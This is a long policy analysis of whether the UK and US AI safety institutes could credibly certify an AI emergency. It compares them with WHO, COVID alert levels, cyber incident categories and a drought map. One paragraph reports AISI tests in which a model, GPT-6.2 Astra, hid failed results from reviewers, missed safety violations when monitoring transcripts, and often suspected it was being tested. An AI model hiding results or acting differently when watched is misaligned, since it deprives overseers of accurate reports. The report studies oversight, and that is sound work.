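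In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposed a clearer division of work. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. This is sensible, but it would not by itself stop a minister from keeping AISI's evidence secret.

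### Silencing a true alarm and ordering a false one

A government could misuse its control by suppressing a correct warning or ordering a false one. Suppression is much easier, because nobody has to lie. An official can ask for another round of tests, classify the report, or leave it unread for two weeks. Each can look like ordinary caution, and some of the people involved may believe it is.

The first Trump administration's treatment of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is a useful precedent. In late February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, spoke frankly about the coronavirus while the President was playing it down. Within weeks Trump and other officials had replaced the CDC as the main public source of information about the epidemic. AP's *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info* reported that the White House later shelved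 the agency's detailed reopening guidelines, and in June installed two political appointees with no public health background to watch its director and scientists.

It was unclear how much the two appointees changed the CDC's work. The agency continued to produce evidence that contradicted the White House, and leaked documents showed that its guidelines had been shelved. CAISSI is far smaller, and its most important results may be classified, so fewer people could reveal a decision to shelve its work.

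A government would find it harder to order a false alarm than to suppress a true one. Testers would have to put their names to results they knew were wrong. The developer has the model, so it could repeat the tests, and it would have a strong reason to publish any discrepancy. In Britain, a minister who told AISI to invent an emergency would also be asking civil servants to break the Civil Service Code. The code protects much better against inventing a finding than against keeping a true one inside government.

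The American government also has little need for a false finding. In June it shut down two models without publishing any finding. A British minister would have slightly more use for one, since a certificate from AISI would make emergency regulations easier to defend in court. Either government would be more tempted to seek a false finding if a law attached automatic consequences to findings.

A more realistic danger is that a government steers testers towards the alarms it wants. In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said the report made clear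 that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The measurements may well be sound, but the administration had chosen to have Chinese models tested, and the Secretary drew a much broader conclusion than the benchmarks could support. A government could do the same to an American company it disliked by having its models tested every month, publishing each weakness, and leaving a friendlier competitor untested. Even if every result were true, the public would get a misleading idea of which company was dangerous.

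An institute can make itself harder to steer by applying the same published conditions to every comparable model. Working jointly with another country makes suppression harder, because both governments would have to agree to stay quiet. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared during the American halt, and AISI's involvement may have helped. But anyone could download Kimi K3, so neither government could stop the other from testing it. The imagined Friday model sits on an American company's servers, so if the White House wanted to suppress a finding about it, it could start by making sure AISI never received the model.

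## What did the UK institute's warning of November 2026 achieve?

The AI Security Institute's most prominent warning so far became public within about a day because the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wanted it to. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed a four-page letter to him on Sunday 29 November 2026. On Monday he repeated the letter's main conclusion to MPs, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international agreement. But he had already talked publicly about the risks of AI for months, and nothing he announced in response required a developer to do anything.

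### What the letter claimed

The letter's main subject is recursive self-improvement. AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and according to The Straits Times, de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that the prospect of this happening without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter's date, explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

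The directors were blunter about safety techniques, writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary from HeadTopics, attributes the same claim to the letter. The directors also saw no reliable evidence that present techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. A company planning to build such a system ought to have that evidence first, although its absence does not show that the techniques will fail.

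These claims support the conclusion Burnham read out to MPs, that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Inc. Russia explains in its account of the letter that this might happen even if people continue to do part of the research. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. Errors those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models.

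Governments may also find out late, because much of this happens during internal deployment. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing a Politico report, adds that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. If so, an institute that waited for clear signs would certify the emergency too late to prevent it.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". According to Inc. Russia, they admitted that they did not know when AI development would speed up or by how much, although it could do so substantially in 2027. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it down, as could models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. These admissions are honest, but the conclusion that Burnham quoted gives no probability, and a minister weighing the risks of acting against those of waiting needs to know whether "could"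 means a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance.

### The evidence behind it

Some of the evidence came from AISI's three years of research on advanced models and their safeguards, but the most striking figures came from developers. Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26 per cent of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now manages nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. OpenAI valued its researchers' use of agents in September at about twice their pay, excluding shares.

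Faisal points out that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's 26 per cent or OpenAI's comparison with pay. OpenAI also based its comparison on the prices it charges customers, so the figure would double if OpenAI doubled its prices. The comparison shows that researchers use agents heavily, but not that the agents' work is worth twice as much as the researchers' own. Some of the work counted in the figure of six working days may be useless too, but a rise from half a day to nearly six within a year is hard to dismiss, even if half of the extra work is waste.

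AISI had little choice but to use such numbers. In October, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found that companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how far new models owe their improvements to ideas from AI. It also found that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The letter is therefore a forecast based on trends, and the companies it warns about supplied much of the data.

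Faisal also describes AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, without saying whether the letter cites them. The tests bear on whether one AI system can check another. Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. That rose to 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, although one would expect the extra information to help. Astra suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, so it may well behave differently in ordinary use.

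### From Saturday to Monday

In September, Burnham had acknowledged in the House of Commons that AI posed "risks to national security". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked him about the model that Anthropic had withheld from AISI.

On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked them what they were finding in their own research, whether the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do. AISI's letter is dated 29 November.

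On Monday Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair other Commons committees and question the Prime Minister. Downing Street posted its announcement at 15:14 and the letter ten minutes later. That evening it also posted Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

This timetable makes it unlikely that the letter alone changed the Prime Minister's mind. A new Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 usually take longer than a Sunday night to arrange, and AISI already had a technical explainer ready for Monday. Downing Street attributed Burnham's view to several days of conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. De Zoete and Burnikell may have written the letter partly to put on record what they had already told him. If so, AISI influenced him mostly before Sunday.

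### Two sets of measures

The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, happened the week before Burnham's appearance. He announced his responses to the attack and to AISI's warning together, so the two sets of measures are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Subject | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | AI's risks and opportunities | Burnham will chair it |
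| "Manchester Compact" on AI | Control of AI | G20 leaders' summit, 27–28 November 2027 |
| International standards from AISI | Control of AI | AISI publishes details before the G20 meeting in Miami, 14–15 December 2026 |
| Offer of AISI's expertise | Control of AI | Companies and other governments decide whether to accept |
| Urgent investigation | DWP attack | Investigators look for the cause |
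| Expert-led review at DWP | DWP attack | Reviewers identify lessons for the rest of government |
| Review of all departments' cyber defences | DWP attack | The Cabinet Secretary commissions it |

Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours, and to add a commitment to review whether its rules should cover government services. The bill was already going through Parliament, so it can't count as a response to the letter or the attack.

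The compact would rest on four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act. According to UA.News, he told MPs that King Charles would hold a session on AI principles at the palace that Friday.

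AISI's standards may prove to be the most useful result. Inc. Russia reports that they will be voluntary and will cover risk management, the monitoring of advanced models and openness about automated research. Each developer now decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it follows its own rules. Although a company that ignored a published standard would face no penalty, the standard would at least let AISI measure every company against the same text, a first step towards conditions it could certify.

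### Did anyone use emergency powers?

Downing Street's announcement mentions no emergency powers. Ministers must lay any emergency regulations before Parliament, so it would have been very hard to use these powers unnoticed. They may have discussed the powers privately, which would leave no public trace.

The attack on DWP came closer to the legal definition of an emergency than anything in AISI's letter. British law counts disruption to the supply of money as damage to human welfare, and UA.News reports that the attack affected payments. Whether it threatened *serious* damage depends on how many people went unpaid and for how long. Even then, ministers can make emergency regulations only if they need new legal provisions, and they could already order an investigation and repair their own department's computers without them.

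The extent of AI's role in the attack was also uncertain. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools and that the government was treating it as AI-enabled. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that investigators had not established who was responsible. Speed is reasonable evidence of automation, but criminals automated attacks long before they had capable AI models.

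Burnham also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown. The increase may come partly from more attacks and partly from victims who have begun to look for signs of AI.

The danger described in AISI's letter was far greater but much harder to fit into emergency law. As reported, the letter did not identify a particular model as the threat or put a date on the harm, so it would have been weak support for a claim that an emergency was "about to occur".

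### Advice that a prime minister repeated

The letter was advice. AISI had published no conditions for an emergency that its directors could certify, and the letter had no legal consequences.

Anthropic had set a threshold of its own. In a document for its November share sale, the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. UA.News reports that AISI's letter also mentions warnings from several authorities and AI companies that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds. But companies can change thresholds they set themselves. AISI could check whether Anthropic had met its own threshold, but the result would not show whether the country faced an emergency.

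The letter did well as persuasion. Within a day, a head of government quoted its conclusion to Parliament, including the admission of uncertainty, without changing "could" to "will". He went further in his own words, telling MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", though he also said it was not "all doom". Politicians often drop experts' caveats, so his keeping them in the quotation is a good sign for a body that wants to report a small chance of a very serious event.

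The letter had much less effect on what developers had to do. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, which they could already do. A committee, a summit and a draft standard were easy for the government to agree to, and none of them would stop a dangerous training run already under way. This response may be proportionate to a warning with so much stated uncertainty. However, the episode is little evidence of what would happen if AISI asked for something harder, such as switching off a model.

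### What if Burnham had wanted it kept private?

The letter would probably have stayed private, at least for a while. Under the Civil Service Code, de Zoete and Burnikell could not have published it themselves, though they could have written again or taken the matter to the Cabinet Secretary.

MPs cannot easily ask for a letter they don't know exists. They would have had few chances to learn of it from AISI's staff, given how long Byrne's committee had waited for a meeting. A journalist who heard a rumour could have made a freedom of information request, but departments normally have 20 working days to reply and can often withhold advice on policies ministers are still developing.

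Without the warning, the public would still have had many of the facts. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported how much they used AI in research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic had appeared earlier in November. But people would not have known that the government's own experts thought safety techniques might not keep up. Ministers could have known of that judgement while talking in public mainly about growth.

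Burnham had good reasons to publish the letter. It supported a diplomatic plan he was about to announce, and he needed an authority to cite besides the companies. As reported, it also contained no request that would hurt an American company or annoy the White House. A prime minister would find it much harder to publish a letter that named one company's model and called for its shutdown, especially if he disagreed with it.

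### Sceptics, developers and Washington

Two of the more detailed sceptical arguments about recursive self-improvement predate the letter, so they do not address it. The objections Salvaggio raised to METR's assessment on 17 November also apply to AISI's letter insofar as it relies on similar evidence. AISI may have seen confidential data that resolves them, but the public cannot check this.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws worldwide to prevent AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. But it calls this risk fairly narrow and warns that a vaguer fear could lead governments to treat all use of AI in AI research as dangerous, or to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine.

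This author and AISI disagree mainly about partial automation. If people can keep real control while AI does most of the work, the narrow rule is enough. AISI's directors worry that control will weaken gradually as people hand over more of the checking, well before anyone decides to let AI run the whole process. The tests of Astra as a reviewer partly support that worry, because a company relying on it would have missed many violations. But Astra would not have to work alone, and people could check a sample of its reviews.

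Others, including Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, wanted Burnham to go further. Harvey argued that developers would not open themselves to scrutiny voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This condition would bind developers, unlike anything in Burnham's response to the letter. But it would require legislation, and a company could respond by withdrawing its products from Britain.

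Anthropic took the most concrete step among developers. Amodei said on 30 November that the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which carries an AP report, does not connect the delay to the letter or to Burnham's call two days earlier. A company probably needs more than a weekend to replan such work, so the only slowdown announced that day may not have resulted from AISI's warning. Burnham had not yet spoken to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

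The United States seemed unlikely to support the compact. AP contrasted Burnham's warning with a social media post from September, in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Trump posted this two months before the letter, so it reflects his general attitude rather than his response to AISI's evidence. But most of the companies that Burnham wants to hold to his four principles are American, and a compact without the United States would have little power over them. The American government will have an early chance to respond at the G20 meeting in Miami, where AISI's proposed standards are up for discussion.

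## How do other bodies with few powers signal emergencies?

Nobody had agreed in advance how a prime minister should respond to a letter like the one AISI's directors sent in November 2026, so Burnham chose the response himself. For other expert bodies with few powers, more of the response is agreed beforehand. The World Health Organization (WHO) can announce an international health emergency, British officials ran a five-level alert for COVID-19, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) grades cyberattacks, and American farm law bases some payments to ranchers on a drought map.

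### The international health emergency

WHO, the United Nations' health agency, gets its authority from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Under Article 12, its director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who makes the final decision. This decision is closer to certification than to the "declaration" that news reports usually describe, because it confirms that stated conditions hold and does not let WHO give anyone orders.

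After the finding, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding. A country that restricts travel more tightly than WHO recommends has to explain its reasons, but WHO cannot fine it.

The regulations have stricter requirements for sharing information. Countries must report public health events to WHO and maintain the capacity to detect them, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* explains. A government has 24 hours to tell WHO about an event once it finds that the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, or it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. WHO may also use unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them.

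WHO took too long to declare an international emergency over Ebola in 2014. It publicly reported an outbreak in Guinea on 23 March, but its director-general, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time the affected countries had reported more than 900 deaths. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating many of the patients, had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails that AP obtained later show that WHO officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. A review panel commissioned by WHO concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable.

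WHO moved faster on COVID-19. Its committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. An independent panel later thought he could have done so a week earlier, but it was more critical of the many governments that did little in February. Britain's first lockdown began more than seven weeks after the declaration. Other governments acted quickly but went against WHO's recommendation not to restrict travel. On 31 January the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China.

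WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) added a higher grade, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that has spread widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and meets other conditions. In the same resolution, WHO's member states asked for a risk assessment approach to inform future findings.

WHO's most recent emergency declaration suggests that it learned from 2014. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, Tedros declared an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency on 17 May 2026, after consulting the affected countries. He apparently did not wait for the expert committee, since WHO published the recommendations from the committee's first meeting on 22 May. News On AIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a public health emergency* (2026) reported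 88 deaths, about a tenth of the number when Chan acted in 2014. It also reported that the outbreak did not meet the conditions for a pandemic emergency and that WHO advised against closing borders.

### Britain's COVID-19 alert levels

Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced five Covid-19 alert levels on 10 May 2020. The system resembled the one for terrorist threats, and a new Joint Biosecurity Centre would run it, according to AOL's *What is the Covid-19 alert level system?* (2020). Like AISI, the centre was a team of officials without a statute of its own. The UK Health Security Agency took over the centre's work in October 2021.

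Within a month, journalists were asking who set the level. PoliticsHome's *No10 confirms chief medical officer ruled covid alert level should not come* reported that Downing Street said the decision belonged to the four nations' chief medical officers, although ministers had earlier indicated that the centre would decide. The centre only gave the doctors data and advice. Later announcements left the doctors' own authority unclear. They "recommend" a change of level in the Department of Health and Social Care's *COVID-19 alert level* (January 2021), and ministers "accepted the advice" in *COVID alert level reduced to two* (Whitty, McBride, Smith and colleagues, August 2022).

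The UK Health Security Agency's *UK COVID-19 alert level methodology* contains the last version of the criteria. A move from level 3 to level 4 depended on a mix of measures, including more than 30,000 estimated new infections a day and growth of at least 25 per cent in hospital admissions over a week. The only condition for level 5 was a forecast by officials that demand for healthcare would exceed capacity within 21 days, nationally or in part of the country. Officials could raise the level quickly but needed at least four weeks of decline before lowering it. The agency said the process was neither automated nor purely statistical.

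The condition for level 5 made "about to occur" specific by requiring a forecast with a deadline. Officials could make that forecast because they knew roughly how many beds the hospitals had and how fast patients were filling them. An AI institute has no comparable figures from which to forecast an emergency.

The levels had no legal consequences. Ministers imposed lockdowns in England under a 1984 public health law, which does not mention alert levels. But Johnson had told the public in May 2020 that the level would show how strict social distancing had to be, so it is fair to ask whether his policy followed the level.

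Restrictions in England often did not follow the UK's Covid-19 alert level. At the start of June 2020 the government let up to six people meet outdoors while the level was still 4. Boris Johnson had said that it would come down to 3, but the chief medical officers refused to lower it until 19 June. In September the level returned to 4, and ministers announced new restrictions the next day. But England's second national lockdown began in November without any change of level, and in December 2021 the government announced restrictions against the Omicron variant four days before the level rose.

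The alert level and government policy were most closely aligned on 4 January 2021, when the level rose to 5 and Johnson announced another lockdown. It is hard to tell whether the level influenced him, because ministers and doctors were looking at the same alarming hospital figures. When the level fell in February, BBC News' *UK Covid alert level drops as NHS threat 'recedes'* noted that this did not automatically ease restrictions. Ministers had published their own reopening plan three days earlier.

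The refusal of June 2020 is still an encouraging precedent for AISI. The chief medical officers were government advisers, and they publicly kept the level higher than Prime Minister Johnson had said it would be. This was easier because the public already knew the scale, so the officers could disagree with him without giving a speech or leaking a document. But Johnson could easily accept their decision, because he could ease the rules anyway.

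The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a changing group of scientists and officials that advises ministers during a crisis, had even less formal standing. It has no statute or scale of its own. On 21 September 2020 it recommended considering a short lockdown, known as a circuit breaker, among other measures. Ministers chose milder restrictions. The government published the minutes on 12 October, and the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker the next day. Ministers imposed a lockdown in England on 5 November, more than six weeks after SAGE's advice. Publication gave the opposition an argument that ministers had to answer, but it did not make them act in time for the short lockdown SAGE had in mind.

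### The national cyber emergency

The NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and has no regulatory powers. In 2018, it and law enforcement launched the current scale of six incident categories. The scale is an agreement about how public bodies will work together and imposes no legal duties on victims or ministers. According to the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure*, the NCSC and law enforcement, rather than the victim, assess an incident's category.

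NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* defines category 1, a "national cyber emergency", as an attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, and leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Because disruption to services must be "sustained", a two-day delay in paying pensions after the November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions would hardly qualify, but a month without payments almost certainly would.

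The same table lists who typically responds. In category 1, ministers and the Cabinet Office lead through COBR, the government's crisis committee, while NCSC coordinates the technical work and advises the victim. The label gives none of them new powers. It is useful because officials who hear "category 1" know whom to call and who is in charge.

The response to a cyber attack does not depend entirely on its category. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted dozens of NHS trusts. IRM (2018), a cyber security company, says that WannaCry was only category 2 because nobody died. Under the current definition that would not fully explain the rating, since severe economic or social consequences are enough for category 1. Ministers still met in COBR. The authorities used their judgement, and Jersey Evening Post's *Cyber security agencies overhaul grading system for online attacks* quotes an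 official who promised that they would continue to do so under the new scale.

In the autumn of 2018, NCSC's head, Ciaran Martin, still said he expected a category 1 attack in the years ahead, according to ITPro's *The UK will face a category one attack in the future*. WannaCry is therefore better evidence about the lower categories than about the top one. The lower categories are used often. A news summary, Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*, reports 429 incidents in one year, of which 204 were nationally significant and 18 highly significant. Grading hundreds of incidents a year gives staff practice and teaches recipients how much each grade matters.

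NCSC's scale already serves part of the purpose of an AI emergency label. If an AI agent shut down hospitals across the country, NCSC could call the attack category 1 without proving that AI was responsible, because the definition depends on the damage. But the scale applies only to attacks that have happened, so the Friday model, which can break into networks but has not yet done so, would have no category.

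### A drought map with money attached

The U.S. Drought Monitor is a weekly map that gives legal force to the findings of experts without powers. Scientists from the University of Nebraska, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the national weather and ocean agency, NOAA, take turns as its author, usually for two weeks at a time. They grade drought from D1 (moderate) to D4 (exceptional), using rainfall, streamflow, soil moisture and other data, and reports from more than 450 experts. U.S. Drought Monitor's *What is the USDM?* calls this a "convergence of evidence", and the map's author has to interpret conflicting data.

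The map's makers say it "does not in itself trigger any political actions", which is true only in the sense that others attach the consequences. For example, the Livestock Forage Disaster Program compensates ranchers when drought ruins their grazing, and these payments depend on the map. The program also covers fire on federal land. U.S. Code's *Supplemental agricultural disaster assistance* provides its legal basis, and eCFR's *Livestock Forage Disaster Program* sets out the detailed rules.

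| Worst drought in any part of the county during the grazing season | Payment |
|---|---|
| Severe (D2) for at least 4 consecutive weeks | 1 month |
| Severe for at least 7 of 8 consecutive weeks | 2 months |
| Extreme (D3) at any time | 3 months |
| Extreme for at least 4 weeks, or exceptional (D4) at any time | 4 months |
| Exceptional for at least 4 weeks | 5 months |

A month's payment is 60 per cent of the monthly feed cost, which is calculated in two ways, with the lower figure used. If that cost is $10,000, a rancher receives $6,000 after four weeks of severe drought, or $18,000 after a single week of extreme drought. Ranchers still have to apply and certify that they lost grazing. But no official has to decide whether the drought was bad enough, and a Secretary of Agriculture who would rather spend the money elsewhere cannot overrule the map.

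Until recently, a rancher needed eight consecutive weeks of severe drought to qualify for a single month's payment. Congress lowered this to four in an act of July 2025. USDA's *Supplemental Disaster Assistance Programs, Marketing Assistance Loans, and Sugar Provisions* (2026) added the change to the regulations a year later, applying it from 1 January 2026. The scientists' definition of severe drought stayed the same. A trigger clause can let experts assess how dry it is while legislators decide how much drought qualifies for public money.

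The clause also needs funding. The 2014 farm bill authorised the program permanently and funded it indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Forage Disaster Program (LFP)*, so Congress does not have to vote on funding for each drought. The program paid out more than $12 billion between 2008 and 2022, in 2022 dollars, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. USDA also uses the map for "nearly automatic" disaster designations. One of the triggers is eight consecutive weeks of severe drought.

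*Experiences with Drought and the Livestock Forage Program in Arizona* (Greene and Crimmins, 2024) draws on interviews with ranchers and land managers to describe how the trigger can misfire. Some ranchers had gone without payment in what they considered a drought. One manager recalled announcing payments to ranchers who replied that they had plenty of feed and water. The map covers many kinds of drought, including low reservoirs, while ranchers mainly care about grass. Arizona's counties are also huge and have few weather stations, and it can rain heavily at one end of a county and hardly at all at the other. With only 14 interviews, the study cannot show how often such errors happen, but its explanations for them are convincing.

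Attaching money to the map also changed how people treat the evidence. Greene and Crimmins report that the map's contributors are wary of some local accounts because the people who send them may profit from a worse grade. Ranchers' accounts therefore count for less, even though ranchers know the most about their own grass. Each map carries its author's name and contact details. One author, David Simeral, has to justify his decisions to politicians who want more drought aid, according to MPR News' *There's a lot at stake in the weekly U.S. drought map* (2018).

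Ranchers gain when the map shows worse drought, but a developer would lose if an institute found its model dangerous, so the pressure on AISI would mostly be to understate the danger. AISI would have reason to distrust a developer's reassuring data, just as the map's contributors distrust some ranchers. The contributors can check a rancher's story against rain gauges and satellites, but AISI often has only what the developer supplies.

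Mistakes would also have different consequences. If the drought map is wrong, some ranchers get money they didn't need or miss out on money they did. A false alarm under a clause that switched off an AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so a legislature writing one would need a stricter threshold than Congress set for drought.

### What gave these findings weight

Published criteria helped outsiders more than they helped the people making the findings. In 2014 critics could compare WHO's inaction with its own rules and call the delay unjustified. The rules did not make Chan act sooner or prevent the committee from dividing in January 2020. AISI could publish conditions for things it can count, such as how often a model takes over a simulated network. It could not easily write a condition for whether harm is three weeks or a year away, and WHO's experience suggests that vague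 conditions make it easy for an anxious official to wait.

A regular publication schedule makes it easier to notice when a report is withheld. The drought map comes out every Thursday, so if an administration held it back for a week, ranchers, journalists and members of Congress would notice by Friday. When CAISI stopped publishing assessments of models in 2026, the public learned of it from unnamed sources, because nobody had been expecting an assessment on any particular day. If an AI institute graded every major model on a fixed schedule, people would notice a missing assessment. The institute would also have to show which models it had not been able to test, such as Mythos 5.1 in September.

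A schedule can also slow an alarm. By established practice, the drought map does not show drought worsening by more than one category a week. This suits drought, which usually develops slowly, though intense heat can dry land out quickly. AI models can improve much more abruptly, as results from AISI's Zero Energy range showed. The COVID-19 alert suits AI better in this respect, because officials could raise the level as fast as they needed to and had to move slowly only when lowering it.

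NCSC's categories are the best example of an agreed response. Ministers accepted in advance that they would lead in a national cyber emergency, when no particular company or minister stood to lose from it. The COVID-19 levels had no such agreement behind them. Johnson tied them loosely to social distancing in a broadcast, and within a month he was easing the rules even though the level had not fallen as he had expected. Neither Britain nor the United States has a public agreement on who does what when its own testers report a dangerous model. British officials can use NCSC's arrangement if an attack is under way. But the developer controls most of the possible responses to a capability that is still inside a company, so an agreed response would have to include the developer, and the American government too if the company is American.

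Access to data is the hardest of these features for AI institutes to copy. WHO is legally entitled to prompt reports from governments, but it also uses other sources. On 31 December 2019, its China office found an online notice from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia, and WHO then asked the Chinese government about them. Outsiders can also learn of an outbreak from hospital patients, doctors, and laboratories in other countries that test travellers. But when an AI model begins to speed up research on its successor, all the evidence may be on one company's servers. An outsider might notice that the company was using more electricity, but would be unlikely to find out why.

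Health and weather bodies can also calibrate their warnings against the past. The drought map's categories roughly measure how rare conditions are. Severe drought means a place is drier than it is about 90 per cent of the time, and exceptional drought means drier than about 98 per cent of the time. Scientists can say this only because they have decades of rainfall records, and they have drawn the map every week since 1999. WHO has made few emergency findings, but epidemiologists have studied hundreds of outbreaks, including many that died out on their own. By the end of 2020 British officials had already seen one wave of COVID-19 fill hospitals, so they had some idea of what a rise in infections would do three weeks later.

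AISI cannot yet say that a model is more dangerous than 98 per cent of what a country normally faces, because it has only about three years of tests and hardly any past emergencies to compare against. Each new model adds to the record of capabilities, and each incident adds a little to what is known about harm. But models change faster than droughts or viruses do, which makes it harder to build a long record with the same measure, as rain gauges have done since 1950. AISI's older tests no longer distinguish between the best models.

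## Would new legal powers make the institutes credible certifiers?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would write the American testing center into law, and a British cyber security bill with a new clause on AI agents was in its late stages. None of the four bills would have an expert body certify an AI emergency, but some of their clauses would help a certifier and others would hinder it.

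### Three American bills

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has made the most progress. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Developers could still refuse to hand over a model, because the bill provides only for voluntary agreements. It also expressly gives the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority.

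Two clauses would have been useful in 2026. One would let the director publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", and the other would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security decisions. White House officials who told the center to stop publishing would then be interfering with a decision that Congress had left to the director. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director for no fixed term, so an official who wanted to stop publication could try to have the director replaced with someone more compliant.

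The confidentiality clause is more troubling. No American government, federal or local, could use information that a developer had given the center to regulate the developer's related activities. This would reassure companies. But if the center found the Friday model dangerous and the Commerce Department ordered the company to switch it off, the company's lawyers could argue that the finding rested on protected information. A court would then have to decide whether the center's own test results counted as protected.

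The bill would authorise $20 million a year, and the center would expire after five years. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. An AP report carried by WSOC-TV puts the center's current $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget, so the bill would raise that share to about a quarter. The $20 million is a maximum, since Congress would have to vote the money separately.

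Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is a weaker basis for certification. It would have the center assess AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information, and the center's stated mission would be to help develop voluntary best practices. Only the center and the company could see material the company considered confidential. The center could give other agencies aggregated information with the names removed, which is enough for a report on industry trends but not for a warning about one company's model, which is useless without the company's name.

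The third text, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal deployment. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in specified ways that include a model evading its developer's control. Auditors licensed by the center would check the developers' work, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

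A developer that discovered a critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model, would have 15 days to tell the center. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a law enforcement agency instead, so the center might learn of the most urgent cases from the police. A dangerous capability that testers found in a laboratory might not count as an incident.
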